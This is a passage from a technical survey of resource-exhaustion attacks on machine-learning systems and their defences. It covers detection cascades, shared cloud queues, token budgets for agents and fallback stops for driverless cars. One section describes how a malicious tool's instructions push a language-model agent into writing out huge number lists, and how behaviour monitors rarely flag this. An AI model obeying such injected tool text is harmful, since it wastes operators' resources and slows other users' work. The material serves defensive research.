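A phone that runs one model can keep one energy budget for it. Larger systems pass work between several models and share hardware between many users, and engineers often limit each part separately. The cost of processing one input in such a system is

C = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + …

where n is the number of times a step runs and c is the average cost of one run. A cut-off limits c. An attacker who can raise n can overload the system while every run stays within its limit. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that caps on work have the same weakness, since an attacker can stay just under each local cap and still overload the whole.

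### One detection can trigger many runs

A roadside camera system might have 100 milliseconds to process each picture. Its detector takes 20 milliseconds and has a limit of 30. For each car the detector finds, the system runs a plate reader, which takes 15 milliseconds and has a limit of 20, and then a database search, which takes 5 milliseconds and has a limit of 10.

| Picture | Plate-reader runs | Total time | Runs that exceed their own limit |
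|---|---|---|---|
| Two real cars | 2 | 60 ms | None |
| 80 false cars | 80 | 1,620 ms | None |

The attack does not slow any single run, so a cut-off tight enough to stop it would also stop ordinary runs. The system also needs a limit on the number of cars. If every run used its full allowance, the detector would take 30 milliseconds and each car another 30, so the system could safely accept only two cars per picture. A shared time budget is less strict. If the system starts on another car only when at least 30 milliseconds remain, it can process three cars at ordinary speed and still never miss the deadline.

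Caps on the number of results multiply along a chain of steps. If each of three steps may pass on 10 items per run, one picture can cause 1,000 runs of the fourth step.

The items also differ in how much computation they require. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied traffic-monitoring software that sends detected people to a face recogniser and detected cars to a plate reader. One face takes about 10 billion arithmetic operations and one number plate about 332 billion. Eighty false people would add about 0.8 trillion operations, and eighty false cars about 27 trillion. A cap on the number of detections would not distinguish between the two attacks.

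### What happens when the queue is full

Li and colleagues tested defences on a version of this software built from fully trained models, although nobody has deployed that exact system. The attacker knew the models and could change each pixel by up to 4% of its range. The researchers tried a stricter confidence threshold for detections, batches of 16 items, and limited-length queues that discard new items when full.

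| Set-up | Pictures per second | Plate-reader runs | Detections discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| No attack, limited queues | 0.550 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter threshold and batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter threshold and limited queues | 0.291 | 215 | 96.1% |
| Attack, batches and limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 96.7% |
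| Attack, all three defences | 0.396 | 199 | 96.4% |

The stricter threshold helped little because the attack produces false detections with high confidence. Batching reduced the resources each run used, but not the number of runs. Only the limited queues made a large difference. They restored 50–69% of normal throughput by discarding almost everything the detector reported.

A limited queue caps waiting time by discarding some of the work. It discards real and false cars alike, because both arrive as a piece of a picture with a label and a confidence score. If ten real cars are among the items and the queue discards 96.7% of items at random, it will keep an average of 0.33 real cars. Judged by pictures processed per second, the system would still appear to have largely recovered. Li and colleagues did not measure how many real vehicles were lost, so the 96% figure describes all detections,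 most of them false. The queues discarded nothing in normal operation, which suggests that a count of discarded items would make a useful alarm.

The timings in the table imply that each test used only about ten pictures, all of them attacked in the attack tests. In a larger test that mixed attacked and ordinary pictures, a single attacked picture among 100 roughly halved throughput, from 0.662 to 0.319 pictures per second, and raised the number of plate-reader runs from 64 to 999. Batches and a stricter threshold then raised throughput to 0.686 without discarding anything, though the plate reader still ran 806 times. The severe choice between delay and lost data therefore applies more to a sustained attack than to an occasional attacked picture.

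Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a budget for each path through the system, based on its normal share of the work. The plate reader would have a quota, and the operator would see when it ran out. This would at least stop false cars from using up the face recogniser's time, but real cars would still compete with false ones for the plate reader, and a traffic jam could exhaust the quota without any attack.

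### A shared queue near its capacity

Extra runs can also delay people unconnected with the attacked input. The *GateDrain* attack by Gu and colleagues, described earlier, makes small devices send more images to a larger cloud model that they all share. Each request still takes its usual 27 milliseconds of computation, so the attack would not trigger a per-inference cut-off.

The devices in their main example process 50 images per second between them. Normally 46% go to the cloud, or 23 per second. The cloud model can process about 36.5 per second, so it is busy 63% of the time. If half the devices send attacked images, all of which go to the cloud, demand rises to

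25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5 images per second

and the cloud model has no spare capacity left. Nobody has sent more images than before.

Waiting time rises steeply as a server approaches full use. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and an unlimited queue, the average wait is

W = ρ / [μ(1 − ρ)]

where μ is the number of requests the server can process per second and ρ is the share of time it is busy. At 36.5 requests per second, the wait is 47 milliseconds when the server is 63% busy, 247 milliseconds at 90% and 2.7 seconds at 99%.

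The queue in *GateDrain* holds at most 64 requests, which take 1.75 seconds to process. Once the queue is full, the system refuses further requests, so delay levels off near 1.75 seconds. The attack raised the 99th-percentile delay, which only one request in a hundred exceeds, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. The effect depends heavily on how busy the system already is. In separate runs with 30 images per second instead of 50, the same kind of attack multiplied this delay by only 1.6.

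### Limits for each user and for everyone

*GateDrain* proposes a defence called Bounded Escalation, which controls how many requests enter the cloud queue. It gives each account an allowance, reserves half of the queue's places for authenticated requests, and serves authenticated users first. An optional global limit caps the total requests from all unauthenticated accounts.

The allowance for each account holds up to 5 requests and refills at 0.69 per second. Over t seconds, n accounts can therefore send

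n × (5 + 0.69t)

requests to the cloud. One account can send about 46 in a minute, which is harmless. An attacker with 250 accounts can send 11,600, over five times the 2,190 that the cloud model can process. The global limit is 20 + 14.95t, or 917 requests in a minute, however many accounts the attacker opens.

The test of the defence used 250 attacking accounts, each sending one cloud request every ten seconds, well below the per-account limit. The delays below are 99th percentiles and cover only requests the cloud accepted.

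| Defence | Delay, authenticated users | Delay, all ordinary users | Refusals, ordinary unauthenticated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per account only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation, no global limit | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation, global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

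Giving authenticated users priority protected them almost completely, but it shifted the delay to everyone else. Only the global limit shortened the queue for both groups, but it refused more than half of the legitimate requests that unauthenticated users' devices sent to the cloud.

That refusal rate follows from the volume of requests. The 13 ordinary unauthenticated devices send about 6 cloud requests per second and the attackers send 25. The limit admits 14.95 of these roughly 31 requests per second, or 48%, and cannot distinguish ordinary requests from the attackers'. Raising the limit to 32 per second cut refusals to about 3%, but the delay for ordinary users rose again to about 1.5 seconds.

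A refused user still gets the small model's answer from the device, but that answer is less reliable. The researchers estimate that accuracy across all ordinary requests fell from 89.7% with no defence to 85.5% with the defence. The system refused only about 1% of authenticated users' cloud requests, so accuracy for unauthenticated users must have fallen more than average.

Most of the benefit came from the global limit. In a separate comparison, a global limit with no priority or account allowances gave ordinary users a delay of 94 milliseconds, against 87 for the full defence, with almost the same refusals. The full defence mattered more when the global limit was loose, because it kept delays short for authenticated users. These results come from a simulated queue with one GPU and no network delay, using processing times measured on a real GPU. The simulation could not add servers as demand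 rose, which many cloud services can do at extra cost.

### A limit on each call leaves the number of calls open

A language-model agent works on a task by calling a model repeatedly and using tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, between calls. If each call may produce M tokens and the agent makes n calls, the total can reach n × M. The single-call token limits described earlier cap M but not n.

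*Beyond Max Tokens* shows how an attacker can raise n. The attacker runs a tool that the agent has a legitimate reason to use, and changes only the text of the tool's instructions and replies. In this text, the attacker tells the agent to work through numbered stages and write out a long list of numbers at each one. If the agent shortens the list, the tool sends the request again. After the last stage, the tool returns the correct result and the agent finishes the user's task.

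Each call had a limit of 16,384 tokens, so the six calls in the researchers' comparison could together produce about 98,000. The attack raised one Llama model's average from 260 tokens per task to 81,830, while the model's success rate fell only from 98.1% to 96.2%. Mistral Large's token use rose 658-fold. The attack was more noticeable on some models. Qwen-3-32B, for example, completed 94.6% of tasks when not under attack, but the attack succeeded without spoiling the task in only 80.5% of cases.

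The attacked tasks also slowed other work on the same machines by about half on average, partly because they took up more memory. A server stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, and during the attacks these filled 35 to 74% of the memory set aside for them, up from less than 1%.

Monitors that checked the agent's behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because writing out the list looked like a necessary part of the job. Limits on the tokens or tool calls in a whole session capped total usage, but attackers adapted to use as much of the allowance as they could. A session limit of 20,000 tokens would still let a task that needs 260 use 77 times as many.

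### Bounded Autonomy

A tighter budget has to follow the task's own needs. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a system in which a trusted program, the host, controls how an agent spends tokens. It works as follows:

1. **Fixed subtasks.** Before the agent starts, the host loads a plan that divides the task into subtasks. The agent can decide how to do each one but cannot add more. The host opens the next subtask only after checking in the business's own records that the previous one is complete.
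2. **One budget per subtask.** The host estimates from ordinary runs how many tokens a demanding subtask needs, and adds a margin. It grants this budget once. The agent cannot get another by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.
3. **Reservation before each call.** The host counts the tokens in the prompt, adds the longest permitted answer and sets that number aside. After the call, it charges the tokens actually used and returns the rest to the subtask.
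4. **A recovery reserve.** If a subtask runs out of tokens or seems stuck, the host stops it. The agent may then resume from verified facts, without the suspect text, using a separate reserve. The reserve holds 10% of the task's total, covers at most three attempts and cannot be refilled.

Suppose a task may use 500,000 tokens and its first subtask is allotted 60,000 of them. The first call has a 12,000-token prompt and a 16,000-token limit on its answer, but the answer takes only 2,000.

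| Stage | Spent | Reserved for the call | Left for the subtask | Not yet granted | Recovery reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| Subtask opens | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 390,000 | 50,000 |
| Call starts | 0 | 28,000 | 32,000 | 390,000 | 50,000 |
| Call ends | 14,000 | 0 | 46,000 | 390,000 | 50,000 |

Every row adds up to 500,000, so the agent cannot exceed the total. However, the host sometimes refuses a call that would have fit within the limit. If the next prompt has 35,000 tokens, the host must reserve 51,000 and will stop the subtask, even if the call would have used only 37,000 with another 2,000-token answer.

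### How well Bounded Autonomy worked

In their survey, Gu and colleagues found no defence that had been tested against an attack passing through at least two kinds of step, with both resource use and the final outcome measured. *Bounded Autonomy*, which appeared later, comes closer than most because it measures both tokens and completed tasks.

Chen and colleagues used 127 test tasks, mostly customer-service work such as changing flights and handling retail orders. They compared their system with an agent that had the same plan of subtasks but none of the controls. Without an attack, the controls hardly changed the overall results. A Qwen model completed 76% of tasks either way and used about 180,000 tokens per task. A DeepSeek model completed 83% without the controls. With them, it completed 86% and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

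The next table shows the Qwen model under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Effect of controls on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text added to later prompts, up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One very large tool reply | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false time-out errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

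The controls removed about 96% of the extra tokens caused by the large tool reply, 65% of those caused by the added text and 29% of those caused by the false errors. The false errors added only about 39,000 tokens, so there was less to remove.

Under the heaviest added-text attack, the controls reduced task success from 57% to 43%. An operator who cares more about finishing the work than about the bill might prefer the unprotected agent here. The recovery reserve, which lets the agent resume after a subtask is stopped at its budget, prevented much larger losses. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, success was between 55% and 64% with the reserve and between 21% and 31% without it.

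Chen and colleagues aim to minimise false interruptions, but they report no rate for them. The similar success rates on ordinary tasks suggest that such interruptions seldom ruined a task, but they do not show how often the host stopped legitimate work that the agent then had to recover. Small losses in particular kinds of work are also hard to judge. For example, the Qwen model's success on retail tasks fell from 69% to 64%, a difference of only about two tasks out of 39.

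The guarantee holds only if the host is secure, every model and tool call passes through it, and the model provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the maximum answer length. The business must also have reliable records that show whether each subtask is complete. A company that runs its own booking agent could plausibly meet these conditions. They are much harder to meet for an open-ended research task, where nobody can list the subtasks in advance or check a database to see whether an idea was good.

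The token total applies separately to each task. An attacker who can start 1,000 tasks gets 1,000 budgets, so a public service would still need a limit across users like the one in *GateDrain*. The ledger counts only tokens. The host separately limits the number and duration of tool calls, but a tool could still use a great deal of energy on each permitted call.

### What a whole-system guarantee requires

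Budgets can add up to a guarantee if every part of a system draws on the same total. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for agents that delegate work to other agents. At each level, an agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out must not exceed its own budget:

c + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B

An agent with a budget of 100 units that spends 20 itself can give its two helpers 50 and 30. Any helper that delegates work must divide its own share in the same way, so the whole group can never spend more than 100. Retries come out of the same budgets. Giving each helper a smaller limit than its parent's would not be enough, because three helpers with limits of 90 could spend 270.

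The rule works only if the software tracks usage correctly when several agents act at once. If two agents both see that 10 units remain and each starts a call that uses 8, together they use 16. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets in real use and found this kind of error in 11 entries of a wider catalogue. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem is real but not how common it is. In a test, agents exceeded their budget in all 30 trials with a carelessly written shared counter, but in none of the 30 trials with a counter that let only one agent at a time check the remaining budget and reserve part of it.

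Time-outs can cause a system to exceed its budget even when the counter is correct. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of two workers that may each make one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A requests its payment but gets no reply, so the controller treats the payment as failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget. Worker B spends it on another payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments on a budget of two, although each decision looked reasonable at the time.

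A cut-off on a GPU can cause the same error if the software returns a stopped run's reservation to the budget while the chip is still working on that run. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the reservation charged until reliable evidence shows what happened. They also require every resource-consuming action to pass through a gateway, because a budget cannot limit resource use that bypasses the gateway.

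The software must also know an action's maximum possible cost before starting it. Khan points out that some providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the answer limit does not cover. An operator who uses such a model needs the provider to limit those tokens separately. Otherwise, the amount reserved for the action may be too small.

### What legitimate users pay

Reserving for the worst case ties up budget that other work could use. Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost of a call, with a median of 2.5. If a call costs 10 units and the software reserves 62, a budget of 100 allows only one call at a time, although ten would fit at their actual cost. More exact estimates brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

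Dividing a budget in advance wastes some of it too. Zhu and Wang show that workers that may lose contact with one another cannot all keep access to the same unspent unit without the risk that it is spent twice. The safe alternative is to give each worker its own share. With 100 calls divided equally between four workers, a worker that needs 40 and cannot reach the others has to stop after 25, even if they have used none of theirs.

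## Does a fallback make a missed deadline safe?

A software agent that runs out of budget can stop and wait for more, but a car travelling at 54 km/h covers 15 metres every second. If a cut-off stops the car's computer before it has finished analysing the road, the car has to act without the result.

Shumailov and colleagues suggested that a confused self-driving car could slow to a stop in its lane while alerting the driver. That may well be right on a quiet street, but it assumes that the car detects the problem early enough and that the lane is a safe place to stop. A robotaxi also has no driver to alert. Gu and colleagues list the fallback policy among the factors that determine whether a slow model causes the whole system to fail. They write that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may effectively have perceived the pedestrian too late to act, depending on how far ahead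 it plans and what its fallback does.

### Acting without the main result

The fallback that needs the least computation is to reuse the last result. A tracking program can predict where each known object has moved since the previous frame. If frames arrive every 100 milliseconds, a pedestrian crossing the road moves about 15 centimetres between them, so a prediction one frame old is usually good enough. After a second without a new result, the prediction may be badly wrong, and it leaves out anyone who has stepped into the road in that time. The system therefore needs to record when each result was current and stop using it beyond a certain age. An attacker who slows the processing of every frame will soon make the last result too old to use.

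A second model, small enough to have a reliable time limit, can supply a fresh result. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds and the small model never takes more than 20, the system could start it at 80 milliseconds whenever the main model is still running. On a shared GPU this may fail, because the small model may have to wait for the main model's job to finish. Running the small model on a separate processor avoids this wait. Running both models on every frame also removes the need to switch, but uses extra energy on ordinary frames.

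Imprecise computation builds the fallback into the task by dividing it into a mandatory part, which produces a usable answer, and an optional part, which improves it. Only the mandatory part needs a worst-case execution time (WCET) and a reserved place in the schedule. An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever the system interrupts it after an initial step. A network with early exits comes close to this, since the system can save the answer from each exit and use the latest one when time runs out. An attack that forces inputs through every layer would then reduce accuracy without making the result late.

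A fallback that returns a partial answer works only if the attacker cannot lengthen the mandatory part of the computation. Partial answers can also be misleading. If the system interrupts non-maximum suppression (NMS) during a flood of confident false boxes, a real pedestrian may be among the candidates that NMS has not reached. The system must therefore mark the list of objects as incomplete, and the car's path planner must treat unchecked parts of the road as possibly occupied.

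The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A decision program monitors the machine's physical state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. In a car, the simple controller might brake according to a distance sensor. The complex software keeps control as long as the sensor detects enough clear road to stop.

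In Simplex, the switch doesn't depend on noticing a late computation, so it also covers wrong results. However, the simple controller needs its own trustworthy information about the surroundings. A program simple enough to verify can react to the distance of an object ahead, but it probably can't tell a drifting plastic bag from a child, so it will stop for some harmless things. It probably also can't predict that someone is about to step off the pavement, so it will react late to some dangers.

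If no other fallback can keep the car driving safely, it must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. Designers can arrange the fallbacks in order. For example, the car could reuse the last result for one frame, rely on a small model for the next few seconds, and stop if the main model has still not recovered.

### The distance a fallback needs

Before a car can stop, it has to detect the failure (t_d), switch to the fallback (t_s) and wait for the brakes to take effect (t_b). At speed v and deceleration a, the total stopping distance is

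d = v × (t_d + t_s + t_b) + v² / (2a)

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and a stationary van is 40 metres ahead. The car takes a camera frame every 100 milliseconds, and each result is due 100 milliseconds after its frame. The car's software declares a failure after three late results in a row. The car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

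| Time after the first late frame was taken | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The van is 40 m ahead | 0 m |
| 0.3 s | Third deadline missed; software declares a failure | 4.5 m |
| 0.4 s | Fallback takes control | 6 m |
| 0.6 s | Brakes take effect | 9 m |
| 4.35 s | Car stops | 37.1 m |

The car stops 2.9 metres short of the van. If the software had taken a full second to declare the failure, the car would have hit the van at about 28 km/h.

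The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, defines the time to collision as the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed. Here it is 40 divided by 15, or about 2.7 seconds. The car needs 4.35 seconds to stop, which looks too long, but it covers less ground each second as it slows. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the right comparison:

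time to collision > t_d + t_s + t_b + v / (2a)

The right-hand side is about 2.5 seconds, so the slack is just under 0.2 seconds. The car could tolerate a fourth late frame before reacting, but not a fifth. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the same sequence would need 130.5 metres.

A Simplex controller could react slightly sooner by checking a distance sensor every 100 milliseconds instead of waiting for three late results. Braking would then start within 0.4 seconds and the stopping distance would fall to 34.1 metres, so the controller has to take over while the sensor still measures at least that much clear road.

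The timer that detects late results needs to run separately from frame processing, preferably on a processor that the attack cannot keep busy. If a car's software checked the time only at the end of each frame, as some detectors do, a delay as long as SlowTrack's would let the car travel about 16 metres before the software detected the first late result.

Declaring a failure sooner causes more false alarms, because results are sometimes late by chance. Suppose one frame in a thousand is late and, as in Kang's measurements, there is a 74% chance that the frame after a late one is also late. At ten frames per second, a run of at least three late frames would begin about once every 12 minutes without any attack, and a car that stopped every time would be unusable. Waiting for ten late frames in a row would reduce the stops to about one every hour and a half, but the car would then travel 15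 metres before reacting.

Worst-case design eases this conflict. If the main system almost never misses a deadline in normal operation, the software can treat even one or two misses as a serious fault.

### Denial of Deadline

A small backup model can keep a car moving, but it usually detects less than the model it replaces. *Denial of Deadline* (Tavori, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this difference.

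The systems studied combine a small local model with a larger one in the cloud. The small model processes every frame and always answers on time. A program called the router sends selected frames to the cloud. A second program, the merger, uses the cloud's results if they arrive before a deadline. Otherwise it discards them and keeps the local result.

Such a design makes sense because the cloud is usually faster but occasionally very slow. Tavori and colleagues cite measurements in which a large detector took 859 milliseconds on a small NVIDIA Orin computer but 147 on an A100 in a data centre. A typical round trip over a 5G network took 68 milliseconds, so the cloud result could arrive in about 215. But one round trip in a hundred took around 3 seconds or longer, so the system needs a fallback even if nobody attacks it.

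The attacker in their study is an ordinary user of the same cloud service. This person sends valid requests, has no access to the models or anyone else's data, and controls only the content and timing of the requests. The attack exploits the way cloud services add servers when demand rises:

1. The attacker sends a short burst of requests that need the large model.
2. The service starts more servers, but they take time to become ready. Meanwhile, everyone's requests wait in a queue.
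3. The attacker pauses until the service has shut the extra servers down.
4. The attacker sends another burst, which again meets a service at its normal size.

In a simulation by Tavori and colleagues, about 4,000 requests sent in bursts raised the 99th-percentile delay for other users from 92 milliseconds to 2 seconds. During the bursts, even the average delay exceeded the merger's 250-millisecond deadline. They also simulated a steady flood of requests, which caused fewer periods of late cloud results than the bursts did.

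They then replayed the delays on Argoverse-HD, a collection of driving videos. The local model was YOLOX-Nano and the cloud model was the more accurate YOLOX-X, which received one frame in every five to ten. The system predicted how the objects in those frames would move so it could also use the cloud's detections on the frames in between.

The attack reduced tracking quality by an average of 7.0 points on HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 that covers both finding objects and identifying them consistently across frames. The local model still answered every frame on time, but most of the benefit of the cloud model was lost.

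The loss varied widely around the average, from 2.0 to 18.7 points, when the researchers applied the same delays to different parts of the videos. Tracking accuracy fell most for trucks, by nearly half, and also fell substantially for bicycles, motorcycles and stop signs.

An attacker would need luck or inside knowledge to cause the largest loss, because the bursts would have to coincide with scenes that the small model handles badly. The study also does not show any effect on driving, since the delays came from a simulated network of street cameras and no car acted on the resulting tracks. It does show that a fallback can meet every deadline while the system gets much worse at tracking.

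The fallback also makes the attack harder to notice, because the service keeps returning results. The merger could raise an alarm when it discards an unusual number of late results, but that count would not measure the harm, because identical delays caused very different losses.

A car that receives such an alarm could slow down. The 2022 EU regulation includes a lower maximum speed among the strategies a driverless vehicle may use when conditions get worse. Suppose the large model reliably detects obstacles at 80 metres and the small one at 40. With the reaction time and braking in the earlier example, the car can stop within 80 metres from about 83 km/h, but to stop within 40 metres it must be travelling at no more than about 56 km/h. If it relies on the small model at 83 km/h, it will detect some obstacles too late to stop.

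Tavori and colleagues did not test any defence. They consider keeping enough cloud capacity for every possible burst very expensive, and suggest studying limits and priorities for users, such as the shared-queue controls described earlier.

### Choosing where to stop

The EU regulation defines a minimal-risk manoeuvre as one that minimises risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The result is a minimal-risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

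Some stops are much easier to carry out than others. The ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies these manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A straight stop needs hardly any perception, but a car that drove straight for 37 metres on a bend with a radius of 200 metres would end up about 3.4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane. For an in-lane stop, the car has to work out where the lane goes, and to pull over to the shoulder it also has to find a gap and check that nobody is coming up alongside.

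Reaching a safer stopping place tends to demand more from the perception system, which the attack has slowed. One remedy is to work out and store a path to a safe stopping place each time the car gets a good result on time. If the next results are late, the car follows the stored path. Someone may walk into that path in the meantime, so the car still needs a simple way of detecting obstacles.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes distinguishing two minimal-risk conditions. The "attainable" condition is the one a vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The "expected" condition is defined without the driving system's limits, so if the steering works and the road has an empty shoulder, people can reasonably expect the car to stop there. A car that stops in a live lane because its tracker is overloaded has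 reached the attainable condition but not the expected one.

International rules leave much of this choice open. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News (2026), the rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, to run audited safety management systems and to monitor performance once the vehicles are in use.

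The rules exist in two versions and are not yet binding everywhere. The first is draft UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months of that notice. The second is a global technical regulation under a treaty that includes the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting that version into national law.

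The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Its examples, which would affect the traffic behind very differently, include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

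The draft considers other road users. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, commented that the global rules cover avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic as well as preventing collisions. But in April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out that the text did not require a report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or when the stop itself led to conflicts (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). Without such reports, regulators could find it hard to learn whether a fallback works well in practice.

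Discussion continued into the autumn, with GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listing a British paper on unresolved issues, including how to define the condition, how to assess its risks and what obligations apply afterwards. Another proposal, from four countries and a road safety group, would require the car to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a proper handover to a human. That seems right for a missed deadline, because a car at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres in the 5 seconds a driver might need to take over, about twice the distance it needs to stop by itself.

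### An attacker who wants the car to stop

If a car stops whenever a result is late, anyone who can delay a result can stop the car. In the earlier camera example, any amplification factor above 1.65 is enough. A strict fallback can therefore cause a blocked road after a modest slowdown that might otherwise have been harmless.

An attacker may not need to slow the computation down. Gu and colleagues treat "denial of action", in which a machine fails to act, separately from attacks that increase computation. A false obstacle in front of a car can have the same effect as a late result.

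Legal requirements can also create triggers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), an amendment on automated valet parking, requires a car to go directly to the minimal-risk condition when it detects misuse or damage. The maximum speed for this kind of parking is 30 km/h, and the car in the earlier example could stop from that speed within about 14 metres. The rule is sensible at that speed, although one stationary car on the ramp of a multi-storey car park could trap many others. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design the feature to avoid harming traffic flow.

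The problem grows when many vehicles run the same software, because one disruptive pattern beside a road might stop every car of a certain type that passed it. There have been no full road tests of such attacks, so this remains a possibility. The consequences of many cars stopping together are better documented, because robotaxis have done it without an attacker.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), which reported no injuries. In November a storm flooded several streets in the city. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Several other robotaxis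 caused jams, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

These incidents show that ordinary events can leave many driverless cars stuck at once, and that a stationary car can become a problem for everyone behind it. They were not attacks, and they are not evidence that resource-exhaustion attacks can stop a fleet. The July incident also connects the two kinds of harm, since a car that is stuck for long enough may no longer have the energy to move when the road clears.

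Under the 2022 EU regulation, a person on board or at a remote centre may ask a stopped car to move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby, if it still can. At that speed, moving 20 metres to clear a junction would take about 12 seconds. But the remote operator doesn't drive the car, so the car's own system must still work well enough to make the manoeuvre safely.

Remote help is also a shared resource that can run out. Suppose 100 cars stop at the same time, five operators are on duty and each car needs two minutes of attention. The last cars would wait about 38 minutes for an operator. An attacker could therefore exhaust the operators' capacity by stopping enough cars.

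### When stopping is the lesser harm

Supporters of a safe stop can reply that a blocked road is much better than a collision. A car that cannot tell what is in front of it has a strong reason to slow down, and an attacker who can only make cars stop is far less able to injure people than one who can make them keep driving without detecting what is ahead.

Waymo's difficulties on California's freeways support this argument. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction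 site. These were not attacks either, but stopping before the closure would clearly have been safer for the people working there.

The reply is strongest at low speeds with good visibility. Suppose a human driver comes up behind a stationary car, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 41 metres to stop from 54 km/h, and usually has more than that on a straight street. Stopping from 108 km/h takes 120 metres, so if a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 79 km/h. Braking suddenly is also dangerous when another vehicle is following closely.

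Stopping can be the wrong choice at any speed if the place is dangerous. A car should not stop on a railway crossing, next to a fire, or in the only lane that an ambulance can use. Some machines have no safe stopped state. A drone that shuts down its motors falls, so its fallback needs a controller that can keep it stable and land it. A heart monitor that stops analysing the signal has to raise an alarm, because the patient may take silence to mean that all is well.

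For a car in a fast lane, carrying on slowly may be safer than stopping at once. If the shoulder begins 400 metres ahead, the car with the small model could reach it in about 26 seconds at 56 km/h, with its hazard lights on. The small model would have to work reliably throughout, even if the attack continued. It would therefore need a limit on its running time that held for any input, a processor that the main model could not block, and enough accuracy to check the shoulder before the car pulled over.
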